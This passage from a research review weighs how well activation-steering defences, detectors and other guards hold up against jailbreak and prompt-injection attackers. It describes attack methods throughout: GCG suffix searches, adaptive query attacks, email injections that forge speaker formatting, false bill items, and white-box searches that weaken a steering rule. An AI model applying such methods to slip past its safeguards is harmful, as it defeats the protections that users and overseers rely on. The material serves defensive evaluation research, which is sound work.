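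In practice, GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to open its reply with a phrase such as "Sure, here's a plan", rather than tracking a refusal score. Many runs also last a set number of steps. But once the opening phrase is very likely, further steps can raise its probability only slightly, so the suffixes may well end up only a modest distance past the point where the model starts to comply.

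There is some evidence that this distance matters. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) statistically analyses which suffixes transfer. Among the properties of the suffix itself, the strongest factor across models was how far it shifted the activations away from the refusal direction. For certain models, transfer also depended on how closely the request's own activation lined up with that direction. The paper then uses these findings to design stronger attacks. A defended model is in effect a new target that refuses more readily, so a suffix that only just beat the undefended model would probably fail on it.

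### Suffixes made with the steering switched off

O'Brien and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Phi-3 Mini. They held two refusal features at a fixed value, the one from their main results and a second they had found. They then tried two sets of GCG suffixes, one found using the gradients of Phi-3 Mini itself and the other using those of a group of Llama 2 and Vicuna models.

| Value of both features | Success, suffixes made on Phi-3 Mini | Success, suffixes made on other models | Accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge) |
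|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.75% | 25.90% | 68.80% |
| 4 | 13.00% | 6.90% | 65.79% |
| 5 | 8.00% | 4.05% | 64.22% |
| 6 | 3.25% | 1.50% | 61.67% |

(The text of the paper gives the first figure as 53.65%.)

The paper labels the suffixes made on Phi-3 Mini "Direct" and the others "Transfer", but the "Direct" search also ran with steering off, so both sets were transferred to the steered model. Without steering, the suffixes made on Phi-3 Mini succeeded about twice as often as the others. Steering cut both success rates by nearly the same proportion, 76% and 73% at a steering value of 4 and 94% for both at 6.

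O'Brien and colleagues suggest that GCG works by suppressing the refusal features, and that holding those features on prevents this. They conclude that steering is an effective countermeasure to GCG. Their explanation is plausible, but the stopping-point account predicts the same numbers. If most suffixes had only just suppressed refusal, a small push would restore it in most cases, whichever model the suffixes came from. Running GCG with the two features held on would help to separate these explanations and show how much of the protection remains when the search takes steering into account.

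The team also ran PAIR, where the attacking model revises its prompts after reading the target's replies. Steering needed far more force against PAIR than against GCG. With one refusal feature held at 6, PAIR still succeeded 82.04% of the time, down from 91.44% without steering. At 12 it succeeded 10.01% of the time, but the model's accuracy on MMLU was then 35.98%, little better than guessing among four answers. Feedback from the defended model is one possible cause of the difference between the attacks, but the PAIR test also used one feature instead of two, a different set of harmful requests and a different judge.

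Russinovich ran a similar transferred attack on CounterSteer, his defence against prompt injection. GCG suffixes made on the undefended model worked on 5 of 8 samples without the defence and on none with it. His 95% confidence interval for the defended rate runs from 0 to 32.4%, so eight samples leave the success rate very uncertain, even for attacks not designed to beat the defence.

### Replaying human attacks

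People write attacks that automated searches don't find, so collections of human attempts are useful too. Russinovich used LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which contestants wrote emails meant to make an assistant reading them carry out the attacker's instructions. The challenge produced a data set of 461,000 attacks. He took all 2,018 texts that had succeeded from start to finish and replayed them in 2,052 episodes against gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Attacks succeeded in 128 episodes without the CounterSteer defence and in none with it. On Qwen3-30B, a replay of 1,537 episodes gave 117 successful attacks without CounterSteer and none with it.

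Only 128 of the 2,052 episodes can show whether CounterSteer adds any protection, because the attack failed against the undefended model in the other 1,924. If the 128 episodes were independent, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, but many of the texts probably share the same tricks, so the true rate could be higher.

The starting rate is low because the contestants were working against the challenge's own models, and a text written for one model often fails on another. Russinovich calculates that only 14.3% of attacks transferred even between the models in the challenge. He warns that "this is replay, not live adaptation". The contestants could adapt to what they faced at the time, but none faced CounterSteer.

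He also cautions that the attack texts that transfer to his models mostly forge the formatting that marks who is speaking, so that an email seems to contain a message from the user. CounterSteer's vector is meant to counter this confusion. He therefore treats the zero as consistent with his account of how the defence works, not as evidence that it protects against a broad range of attacks.

### What a failure settles

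Fixed prompt sets take little effort to run and make defences easy to compare, but they are most useful because a failure is hard to explain away. If a defence can't stop prompts written by people who had never heard of it, there is no need to test it against attackers who know about it.

Spotlighting is a defence that marks off untrusted text and tells the model to treat it as data. In Russinovich's comparisons on AgentDojo, a benchmark of assistant tasks with instructions planted in the tool output, fixed attacks compromised gpt-oss-20b in 48.3% of episodes without a defence and in 42.0% with spotlighting. The fixed attacks already showed that spotlighting gave little protection, so an adaptive attack could add little to that finding.

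For this reason, two audits published in 2026 chose attackers who don't adapt. Neither covers steering, but their reasoning applies to it. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) examined six defences that process or screen the user's input, several with mathematical guarantees. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. They argue that a defence whose conditions fail against off-the-shelf attacks "cannot appeal to adaptive robustness as an excuse".

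For each defence, the researchers wrote down the assumption it relies on and predicted the results if the attacks violated it. A perplexity filter, for example, assumes that attacks look like statistically strange text, as GCG suffixes do. The 100 prompts are mostly fluent stories and role-plays, so the filter should miss them, and it detected none at any of five thresholds. The average attack success rate over the six models was 13.33% without a defence, and ranged from 10.66% to 16.00% with the five defences they tested on single prompts.

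Those averages hide the fact that fixed prompt sets can be too easy. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so a defence had nothing to improve on those models. Nearly all the successful attacks were on Phi-4, where 24% succeeded, and Granite 4.1, where 56% did.

Small differences in attack success rate are also hard to interpret. The rate on Phi-4 fell from 24% to 11% with the perplexity filter, but the filter detected nothing, so it can't have changed any replies. The drop must have another cause, perhaps generating the replies again or the judge. Pratap and colleagues also highlight a rise on Phi-4 from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM, a defence that scrambles some characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote. They attribute the rise to the defence, but it is about the same size as the unexplained drop. Their broader finding that none of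 these defences gave consistent protection doesn't depend on this rise.

In the other audit, Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, three other detectors that use a model's internal signals, and a perplexity filter on four models and twelve families of jailbreak. Their attacker submits published prompts and has no access to the detector. They note that attackers who optimise against such detectors can evade them, but they leave out such attacks because they want to know whether the detectors already have trouble with public ones. The detectors did have trouble, and much of it came from how their designers had measured success.

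### Fixing the false alarm rate first

A detector gives each prompt a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts. A detection rate on its own is close to meaningless, because a detector that flagged every prompt would catch every attack. The usual remedy is to choose a tolerable false alarm rate and set the threshold from harmless prompts. For a rate of 5% and 200 harmless prompts, the threshold goes where 10 of them score above it. One can then compare detectors by their detection rates at the same false alarm rate.

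Tehabsim and colleagues found that the choice of harmless prompts used to set a threshold matters as much as the choice of false-alarm rate. When they set MTK's threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the model, instead of the intended 5%. They estimate that chance alone could raise the rate to about 9%.

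Resetting the thresholds using real users' prompts reduced false alarms, but the detectors also caught far fewer attacks. On Llama 2, MTK had caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across the twelve families while flagging 23.6% of real users' harmless prompts. With the new threshold, the same detector caught an average of 57.0% of the same attacks and flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts.

Detection of a single attack family can depend even more on the false alarm rate. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a false alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Two papers could correctly report these different detection rates for the same detector if they allowed different false alarm rates.

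A detector can have a high AUROC, a common summary measure, and still miss nearly all attacks at a practical threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. MTK's AUROC for SAA on Llama 3 was 0.918, but it caught only 0.2% of SAA prompts at a 5% false-positive rate. At a stricter 1% rate, no detector that used internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

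Most steering defences have no alarm, but they face the same trade-off, because stronger steering makes the model refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested their single refusal feature on WildGuard, a collection of prompts that includes disguised harmful requests. Without steering, Phi-3 Mini refused 58.33% of the unsafe prompts and 6.03% of the safe ones. With the feature held at 10, it refused 90.65% and 40.63%. At 12, it refused 96.02% and 68.36%, so the last increase added about 5 percentage points to refusals of unsafe prompts and about 28 to refusals of safe ones. For the two-feature setting that did so well against GCG, the results include benchmark accuracy but no refusal rate for safe prompts, so we can't tell how many harmless requests it refuses.

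The comparison by Chen and colleagues shows how much refusals of harmless questions can change a ranking of defences. On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers had a slightly better average StrongREJECT score over the six jailbreak families than the team's own method, 3.85 against 4.01. But with circuit breakers, the model also refused 49.0% of the harmless questions in OR-Bench, which are close to the boundary between safe and harmful. The model refused 16.6% with the team's method and 7.4% with no defence. A fair comparison would tune each defence to refuse the same share of harmless prompts before replaying the attacks.

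Whoever ran that contest would still have to decide which harmless prompts to count. OR-Bench's questions are deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals than these figures suggest. Testing on Dolly instead would understate refusals, as the detectors' thresholds showed.

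## How far does an attacker get by sending queries to the defended model?

A query attacker sends prompts to the defended model and uses each refusal to revise the next prompt, unlike an attacker who only replays old prompts. Query attacks require no weights or gradients, so anyone with a chatbot account can run one, as can anyone who can post text where an assistant will read it.

### What each reply gives away

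In a query attack, the attacker proposes inputs, sends them to the defended model, scores the results and revises the most promising inputs for the next round. A person can propose the inputs, or a second language model can, as in the PAIR attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran against their refusal feature.

An attacker's progress depends on how much each reply reveals. If a service returns only text and the model refuses 100 prompts in a row, the attacker can't tell which prompt came closest. If the service also returns the probabilities of the model's next tokens, the attacker might see that one prompt raised the chance of a compliant opening from one in a million to one in a thousand, and build on that prompt. Nasr and colleagues treat these as two separate black-box settings, alongside a third, white-box setting.

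An attacker who sees only text can construct a score to guide the search. For one of their attacks, Nasr and colleagues had another model read each result and grade the attempt from 1 to 10, because a plain yes or no would have reduced the search to random guessing. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) count successes instead in *AutoDojo*, a benchmark that writes new prompt injections against a given assistant and its defence. The attacker plants one text that several users' assistants will read, and learns only how many of them carried out the planted action. It can then build on the texts that fooled the most assistants. Ma and colleagues consider this feedback realistic, since a thief who diverts payments can count the payments that arrive but not the attempts that failed.

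### Twelve defences, four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, none of which steers the model at inference time. Three add or rearrange instructions in the prompt, three retrain the model, four put a filter around it, and two rely on a test whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know. For each defence, they used whichever of four kinds of attacker seemed most likely to succeed.

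| Attacker | How it finds the next attempt | Budget | Used against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | GCG, following the model's gradients | Typically 500 steps | One prompting defence |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model proposes, sees the reply and a score, and is retrained on the results | 32 sessions of five rounds per target | Four defences |
| Search | A language model rewrites earlier attempts, eight at a time | Up to 800 queries per scenario | Eight prompt injection defences |
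| People | Contestants watch the assistant work and edit their text | No fixed limit, usually fewer than 500 people per scenario | Prompt injection defences |

Most of the 12 defences had reported attack success rates near zero in their own papers, but these attackers raised most of the rates above 90%. The rate against Meta SecAlign, a model fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% under the fixed attacks in AgentDojo to 96% under search. Against RPO, which adds an optimised protective text to the prompt, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and GCG 96%. The lowest rate among the filters was 71%, for PIGuard, and in those tests the attacker also received the filter's confidence score after every attempt.

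An automated attacker can learn to exploit its scorer instead of the model. In one case it found that repeating a phrase many times earned a high score without showing anything about the defence, so the team checked the successful attacks by hand.

The rates need to be compared with those the same search achieved against the undefended model. These are some of the results on 80 AgentDojo samples for two models from 2025.

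| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The median number of queries before the first success excludes scenarios where the search never succeeded. On GPT-5 Mini the fixed attack failed even without a defence, so a test that used only that attack would have given any defence a perfect score. Spotlighting gave almost no reduction on Gemini but a relative reduction of 37% on GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard gave a 29% reduction on Gemini, but the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed fell from 74% to 39%.

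MELON barely changed the final success rate on GPT-5 Mini, but it nearly doubled the number of queries the search needed. Nasr and colleagues give little weight to such delays because they wanted to know whether a defence holds against an attacker with plenty of computing power. They argue that a defence isn't secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics cards. A company that can limit or ban its users may care more about the delay. The search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so the budget that matters is smaller than the 800-query limit suggests.

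### Crowds against a single search

The team compared the search with human participants in its competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. The comparison covered 29 scenarios, each pairing a model and a defence with a task. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, using up to 800 queries in each, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

That comparison favours the human contestants, because a scenario counted as broken if any of them broke it, while the search ran only once on each. Of the three who tried all 29 scenarios, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs would help the search a lot. The contestants could also watch the assistant's reasoning and tool calls as they happened, which someone who hides text in a stranger's email can't do. But nobody told them whether a defence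 was running.

A defence can greatly reduce the success rate of individual human attempts and still fail when many people attack it. In the MELON scenario, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the defence, and 0.4% succeeded with it. If attempts were independent, 17 of them would give about an 86% chance of at least one success against the undefended assistant, and about 500 would give the same chance with MELON. That is a large improvement if each attacker gets 20 tries, but a small one if hundreds of people are competing.

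### What it is worth to know the defence

MELON also tests how much an attacker gains from having knowledge as well as queries. The defence runs the assistant twice, once on the user's real request and once on a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If both runs produce the same tool call, it treats the call as coming from the retrieved text and raises an alarm.

Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about how the defence worked. By chance, it found texts that triggered the planted action only in the run with the real request. When the team gave the search full details of the paper and its implementation, it soon found texts designed to produce this difference, and its success rate rose to 95%.

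Feedback alone therefore accounted for most of the attacker's success here. That may not hold for other defences, because many ordinary injections can get past MELON by luck. A defence that is harder to get past by luck might stop an uninformed search almost completely and still fail against an informed one.

### Does the lesson carry over to steering?

Circuit Breakers is the closest of the 12 defences to steering, since its retraining targets the model's activations. The reinforcement learning attacker succeeded on 100% of its targets from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, but it had more information than an ordinary chatbot user. Its score combined a safety classifier's verdict with the probability that the defended model assigned to the harmful text the attacker wanted, and a service that returns only text doesn't reveal that probability. The attacking model also received the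 methods section of the Circuit Breakers paper.

A weaker attacker, who can only send queries, still often succeeded. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), a second model scored 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks on the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B as successful. There were 20 attacks per objective, each with at most ten turns and ten chances to back up and rephrase. Zou and colleagues had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks that the model had not been trained on. Different requests and judges could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

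How much of this applies to steering depends on the type of rule. Nasr and colleagues blame the failures of retrained models on training against a fixed collection of attacks, which doesn't prepare a model for new ones. A learned steering rule such as AlphaSteer has the same weakness if its fitting prompts leave out some kinds of attack. The team also argues that an attacker can fool a filter and the model at the same time, and this criticism applies to triggered rules such as CAST.

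A fixed vector that the system always adds is least like any of the 12. It has no trigger for an attacker to avoid, and it need not be fitted to particular attack texts. This type of steering defence therefore needs separate evidence, though it isn't necessarily safe, because a vector of fixed strength can still be too weak for some inputs. CounterSteer has the most detailed query tests of this type of defence.

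### Twenty-four wordings against CounterSteer

Russinovich separates two kinds of attack. In a tool hijack, the planted text makes the assistant call a tool the attacker chose. In parameter manipulation, the assistant makes the call the user wanted, but with a detail the attacker supplied, such as the wrong account number on a payment.

His first query test used 18 development samples, which are the ones used to build the defence. He tried 24 wordings of each kind of attack on each sample, combining six levels of claimed authority with four voices. A sample counted as broken if any of the 24 worked. With CounterSteer running on gpt-oss-20b, tool hijack broke 3 of the 18 samples and parameter manipulation broke 13. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 6% to 39% for tool hijack and 49% to 88% for parameter manipulation.

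There is no run of the tool hijack search against the undefended model, so it is unclear how much of that good result is due to CounterSteer. For parameter manipulation, Russinovich ran the same search against the undefended model and three other defences.

| Defence on gpt-oss-20b, parameter manipulation | Samples broken, of 18 | Share of all 432 attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 70.8% |
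| Spotlighting | 18 | 59.5% |
| CachePrune | 17 | 60.4% |
| CounterSteer | 13 | 30.3% |
| SecAlign | 1 | 0.2% |

CachePrune removes parts of the model's stored record of the text it has read, and SecAlign retrains the model to ignore injected instructions. CounterSteer's relative reduction in attack success is 57% if we count attempts but 28% if we count samples, because the attacker gets 24 tries on each sample. The successes are also concentrated in certain samples. If every attempt had an independent 30.3% chance of success, 24 attempts would break practically every sample, but all 24 failed on five samples.

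These figures use the loose definition of success. Under the strict definition, which requires the attacker's exact text, only 2 of 864 attempts against CounterSteer succeeded, counting both kinds of attack. That is less impressive than it sounds, because only 7.6% of the parameter attempts against the undefended model succeeded by that definition.

This was a modest search. It tried all 24 wordings on every sample, whatever the model replied, and the wordings came from the same grid that Russinovich had used to fit the steering vector. An attacker who could write freely might do better, which he lists as untested. SecAlign had also been trained on wordings from this grid, so its near-perfect result may not hold for other wordings.

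The weakness seems to come partly from the vector, which Russinovich fitted to injections that claim authority, while some of the most successful parameter attacks used bland wording that claimed none. He also trained probes to predict whether an attack would succeed. They did little better than chance from the planted text (an AUROC of 0.527), but reached 0.82 to 0.90 from the point where the model writes the manipulated detail. CounterSteer edits activations only while the model reads tool output, so it may act too early. But adding a second edit at every step of writing helped very little, and 11 of the 18 samples were still broken.

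He found an addition to the defence that cut the share of successful parameter attempts from 30.3% to 14.1%. On held-out tests, however, it let through 16.7% of parameter attacks in web pages, compared with 4.2% for plain CounterSteer, and he rejected it. The held-out percentages come from only 24 samples, but the reversal is a good reason to be cautious about choosing a defence based on a small query test.

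### Six rounds of rewriting

Russinovich's second test used the AutoDojo attacker, which does adapt to results. It begins with a few existing injections, ranked by how many assistants they fooled. In each round, a language model reads the ranking, proposes what sort of defence might be responsible, and writes one new injection. Ma and colleagues tested AutoDojo on ten defences and five models, and found that adapting was often enough to undo a good result on fixed attacks. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini, but let through 28.0% after the attacker had adapted. None of the ten defences steers activations. Each works on the prompt, filters the text or restricts what the assistant may do.

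Russinovich gave the attacker four starting texts and six rounds, across 36 combinations of task area, attacker's goal and place to plant the text. For each defence, the table shows the average success rate of the best text found and the share of ordinary tasks that gpt-oss-20b still completed, relative to no defence.

| Defence | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary tasks kept, gpt-oss-20b |
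|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 73.0% | 37.7% | 100% |
| CounterSteer | 17.5% | 18.8% | 30.7% | 90.6% |
| AGRI | 14.3% | 41.1% | not run | 78.0% |
| Protect AI filter | 14.6% | not run | not run | 47.2% |
| SecAlign | 16.0% | not run | not run | 90.4% |
| PIGuard | 16.6% | 36.0% | not run | 58.2% |
| CachePrune | 30.5% | 55.8% | 25.2% | 88.7% |
| PromptGuard-2 filter | 52.7% | 67.0% | 36.9% | 100% |
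| Spotlighting | 58.5% | not run | not run | 92.5% |

CounterSteer's relative reduction in attack success rate is 74% on both gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, but only 19% on Llama 3.1 8B, where CachePrune did better. Russinovich considers the undefended rate on Llama too low to separate the defences. That is a fair point about the ranking, but the 30.7% success rate on Llama is still the highest against CounterSteer in the table.

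Four defences were slightly safer than CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b. Two of them, the Protect AI filter and PIGuard, stopped the assistant from doing about half of its ordinary tasks. AGRI, which uses a probe on the activations to decide when to insert a warning into the model's reasoning, stopped it from doing 22%. SecAlign was about as good as CounterSteer on both safety and ordinary tasks, but it needs retraining. These numbers are consistent with the paper's claim that no other defence without retraining was safer with a similar loss of ordinary work. However, they come from the designer of a competing defence, who had to write his own versions of AGRI and CachePrune. Reruns of other people's defences can go badly wrong, as the conflicting results for CAST and Surgical showed.

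Most attacks that got past CounterSteer needed no rewriting. On gpt-oss-20b, the four starting texts already succeeded 14.7% of the time, 84% of the final rate, and six rounds of rewriting added 2.8 percentage points. Rewriting added about 7 points against each of the two strongest rival defences. Russinovich takes this to mean that the attacks that still succeed are not products of optimisation.

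Six rounds may have been too few. The attacker tried about ten texts per combination, whereas the search by Nasr and colleagues needed a median of at least 13 queries for every pairing of model and defence, and more than 100 for one pairing. These counts are not directly comparable, because AutoDojo tries each text on several user requests. Ma and colleagues argue that a small budget is enough, because every round starts from a text that already works somewhere and has a diagnosis to guide it. That argument is weaker against a good defence, where most texts score zero and there is little to diagnose. Russinovich says he has not measured anything beyond six rounds.

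The AutoDojo attacker also isn't told which defence it faces, so its results should be compared with the 76% that an uninformed search achieved against MELON. Nobody has published a CounterSteer equivalent of the 95% that an informed search achieved. Russinovich ran gradient attacks with full knowledge of the vector, but those search differently.

Banking tasks accounted for many of the attacks that still succeeded. With CounterSteer, the success rate on these tasks was 45.8%, down from 85.0%. In these tasks the user asks the assistant to pay whatever a document says, so the attacker can plant a false item on a bill without giving the model any instruction. Ma and colleagues likewise found much higher success rates when the user let the retrieved content determine the action. Steering the model away from treating text as an instruction can't be expected to stop a false bill. Russinovich puts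 such cases outside his threat model, although they count towards the 17.5%.

### Jailbreaks

CounterSteer was tested against prompt injection. There appear to be few published tests of steering defences against jailbreak attackers who query the defended model. O'Brien and colleagues' runs of PAIR and Crescendo are early examples, and there seems to be no competition in which people attacked a steered model directly. Work on multi-turn attacks tends to test other kinds of defence. In *MT-JailBench* (2026), a multi-turn attack called CrescendoX succeeded at least 79% of the time against each of three defences on Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, but two of those defences process text and the third is a guardrail that looks for unsafe conversations.

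The best recent example is *MASCing* (te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which defends mixture-of-experts models with a method closely related to activation steering. In these models, a router scores many small sub-networks for each token and uses only the few with the highest scores. MASCing adds fixed numbers to those scores so that the router more often picks sub-networks associated with refusal. Like a steering vector, it doesn't change the model's weights.

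The MASCing evaluation assumes an attacker who chats with the model through an ordinary interface and sees only its replies. The attacker knows that MASCing is running and how it works, but not the numbers it adds to the model's activations. The attacker gets up to ten rounds of conversation, ten rephrasings and five trials per objective, and succeeds if any reply is harmful. Against this attacker, the average defence success rate was 30.7% without MASCing and 74.3% with it.

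MASCing cut the adaptive attacker's success rate from 69.3% to 25.7%, a relative reduction of 63%. In the main multi-turn tests, where the attacks did not take the defence into account, it cut the rate from 47.5% to 16.1%, or by 66%. The averages in the two tests may not cover the same models, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that the adaptive attacker was more successful both with and without the defence, and that MASCing removed about the same share of successes in both tests.

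## How much protection is left when the attacker knows the whole defence?

In the published tests, most of the protection remains. Four teams have attacked their own steering defence with full knowledge of how it works, and all four defences still stopped most of the harm. One team also tested a plain refusal vector for comparison, which lost about half of its protection. Three of the four papers (AlphaSteer, *Steering Beyond the Support* and CounterSteer) are already listed as testing full white-box access. The fourth paper tests a defence for a model that reads images as well as text.

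### What full knowledge covers

An attacker with full knowledge has the base weights and knows the layers and token positions where the steering rule acts, the vector or map it uses, its strength and, for a triggered rule, the threshold. For example, on Mistral 7B v2, Chen and colleagues use a small neural network to edit the activation of the last token in 20 steps of size 0.2. On Llama 3 8B, they edit a different token in steps of 0.05.

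An attacker who knows the whole defence can run an exact copy of the defended model and take gradients through it. A search on the undefended model tends to stop too early, but this attacker can see that the defended model still refuses and keep searching.

Some rules also give this attacker a second way to succeed. A fixed vector shifts the activations equally on every prompt, so the attacker has to overcome that shift. AlphaSteer's edit depends on the activation and is close to zero for harmless prompts, so the attacker can also look for a harmful prompt that the rule barely edits. An informed attack can therefore just run its search with the rule switched on, or it can also try to weaken the rule's edit.

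How much an attacker can learn about a rule from its gradient depends on the rule's form. If the rule is h′ = h + λr, the derivative of h′ with respect to h is the identity matrix, so the gradient passes through the edit unchanged. For AlphaSteer the derivative is I + λΔ, a matrix the attacker knows. A trigger switches on abruptly and has no useful gradient, so the attacker needs an approximation.

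Chen's network is a special case because its ReLU units make its output piecewise linear, with a constant slope within each piece. The edit follows that slope, so for small changes to the prompt it behaves like a fixed vector, and the gradient contains almost no information about how the edit would change with the prompt. GCG partly makes up for this by testing candidate suffixes and keeping the best one, but full access doesn't guarantee an effective attack.

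### Searching through a steering network

Chen's team ran two informed GCG attacks on Mistral 7B v2. The first searched for suffixes while the steering rule was running. The second also had access to the steering network and searched for suffixes that the network would steer only weakly. The team doesn't report how many steps or requests it used alongside the results, so the attack budget is unclear.

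Without a defence, the average StrongREJECT score was 63.34 out of 100. Ordinary GCG suffixes, made without regard to the defence, scored 7.10 with steering on. The first informed attack raised this to 12.55 and the second to 15.54. The relative reductions are

- ordinary GCG: 1 − 7.10/63.34 = 89%
- search through the defence: 1 − 12.55/63.34 = 80%
- search that also targets the steering rule: 1 − 15.54/63.34 = 75%

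These are reductions in an average grade, not in the share of attacks that succeeded.

The defence still removes three quarters of the harm, but the harm that gets through has more than doubled, from 7.10 to 15.54. The reduction would matter more to a provider deciding whether to add steering, because the alternative is no steering, while the increase would matter more to someone who had planned around the 7.10.

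The choice of attacker also matters far more here than the choice of defence. In the main comparison on Mistral, the team's method scored 7.10 against ordinary GCG and AlphaSteer scored 8.22, a gap of 1.12 points. The strongest informed attack raised the score of the team's method by 8.44 points, to 15.54. The informed score is worse than every rival defence's score against ordinary GCG, the highest of which is 10.56. This doesn't show that the rivals are safer, because nobody ran an informed attack on them, but a team that publishes a harder test can look worse in a careless comparison.

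Chen and colleagues could probably recover some of the lost protection by taking more steering steps with the network, though they didn't vary the number of steps under an informed attack. In their tests on known jailbreaks, more steps lower the StrongREJECT score, but the gains shrink beyond roughly 16 to 32 steps and the model refuses harmless questions more often. On Mistral, their default of 20 steps already raises refusals of OR-Bench's borderline questions from 1.7% to 20.7%.

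### A fixed vector against a learned rule

Sheng and colleagues ran an informed GCG attack for 200 steps on Llama 3.1 8B. It succeeded 42.5% of the time on the undefended model, 20.5% with a fixed refusal vector and 4.5% with AlphaSteer.

To see how much protection each defence lost against an informed attacker, we can compare these figures with the paper's main results for an ordinary GCG attack on the same model. That attack succeeded 42% of the time without a defence, never with the fixed vector, and 3% of the time with AlphaSteer. The informed attacker's success rate was 20.5 percentage points higher against the fixed vector and 1.5 points higher against AlphaSteer. The reduction in attack success relative to no defence fell from 100% to 52% for the fixed vector, and from 93% to 89% for AlphaSteer.

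The two tests are only roughly comparable. The main comparison uses 100 requests, and the appendix with the informed attack doesn't give a sample size. Percentages that end in .5 can't come from a single run of 100 requests, so the samples must differ. The undefended rates are almost identical, which suggests that the two tests are about equally hard. The 1.5-point change for AlphaSteer is small enough to be chance, but the 20.5-point change for the fixed vector is too large for that.

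The informed attack also reversed the order of the two defences. Against ordinary GCG on Llama 3.1, the fixed vector blocked every prompt and AlphaSteer was the weakest of the six defences, but all six blocked at least 97% of the prompts, so their scores were very close. Against the informed attack, AlphaSteer was ahead by 16 points. This is only one pair of defences on one model, but it shows that a ranking based on old prompts can change when the attacker searches through each defence.

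AlphaSteer's better result is a little surprising, because on malicious prompts its edit is meant to be approximately the same refusal vector that the fixed version uses. Sheng and colleagues think it did better because its edit changes with the prompt, which makes the search harder. This could mean that the prompts the attacker needs are rarer, or that they exist but GCG has trouble finding them. The difference could also come from the fixed vector's strength, which the appendix doesn't report.

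A third possibility is that an attacker's suffix could make AlphaSteer's edit larger. The edit is a matrix times the activation, so it would grow if the suffix moved the activation further along the directions the matrix responds to, whereas a fixed vector would stay the same size. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The test of AlphaSteer resembles the first of Chen's two attacks. GCG had access to the steering method, but Sheng and colleagues don't describe any attempt to find prompts that the matrix would edit only weakly. That second kind of attack raised the score most against Chen's network, and it is an obvious one to try on a rule meant to leave harmless-looking activations alone.

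### A patch on an image

The fourth defence protects vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models are often easier to jailbreak than their text-only counterparts, and even a blank image can weaken their refusals. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a steering rule, JRS-Rem, that removes part of the effect an image has on the model's activations.

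They start with harmful requests only. For each layer, they average the activations on requests the model refused and on requests it answered, then subtract the first average from the second. They scale the result to length 1 and call it the jailbreak direction, d. It is close to the refusal direction with its sign reversed, except that both groups of prompts are harmful.

When a user sends an image with some text, the defence also runs the model on the text alone. The difference between the two activations, g = h − h_text, is the effect of the image. The rule is then

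h′ = h − (g·d)d, if (g·d)/‖g‖ > 0.2

where g·d measures how far the image moved the activation along the jailbreak direction. The condition compares that movement with the total size of the image's effect. If the rule fires, the activation returns to the position along d that it would have had without the image. The edit applies to the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply.

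Wei and colleagues attacked this defence on LLaVA 1.5 7B, an open vision-language model. Their attacker had the defended model, the jailbreak direction for every layer, the threshold and the removal rule. They used 100 harmful requests from HADES, a collection that pairs such requests with images. The attacker could replace the top quarter of each image with a patch, but had to use the same patch on all 100 images. Each search for a patch ran for 3,000 steps, and the team scored each patch on the same 100 examples used in the search.

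| Attack on LLaVA 1.5 7B | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Patch made on the undefended model, no defence | 79% |
| Same patch, with JRS-Rem | 12% |
| Informed patch, light emphasis on the trigger | 14% |
| Informed patch, medium emphasis on the trigger | 6% |
| Informed patch, heavy emphasis on the trigger | 12% |

The best of the informed patches broke two more requests out of 100 than the uninformed one. This lowered the relative reduction from 85% to 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Success rates also don't rise steadily with the emphasis on the trigger, and one informed patch did only half as well as the uninformed one. An attacker could try all three patches, which would break between 14 and 32 of the requests, depending on how much their successes overlap.

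These figures should be compared with how often the requests succeed with no patch. In the main experiments, the same type of HADES image succeeded 84.9% of the time on the undefended model and 12.4% of the time with JRS-Rem. The samples differ, but the patch doesn't seem to have helped the attacker even on the undefended model. It covered a quarter of an already effective image and may have hidden something useful. So most of the successes behind the 12% and 14% could be requests that would have got past JRS-Rem anyway, and the informed search may have added very little.

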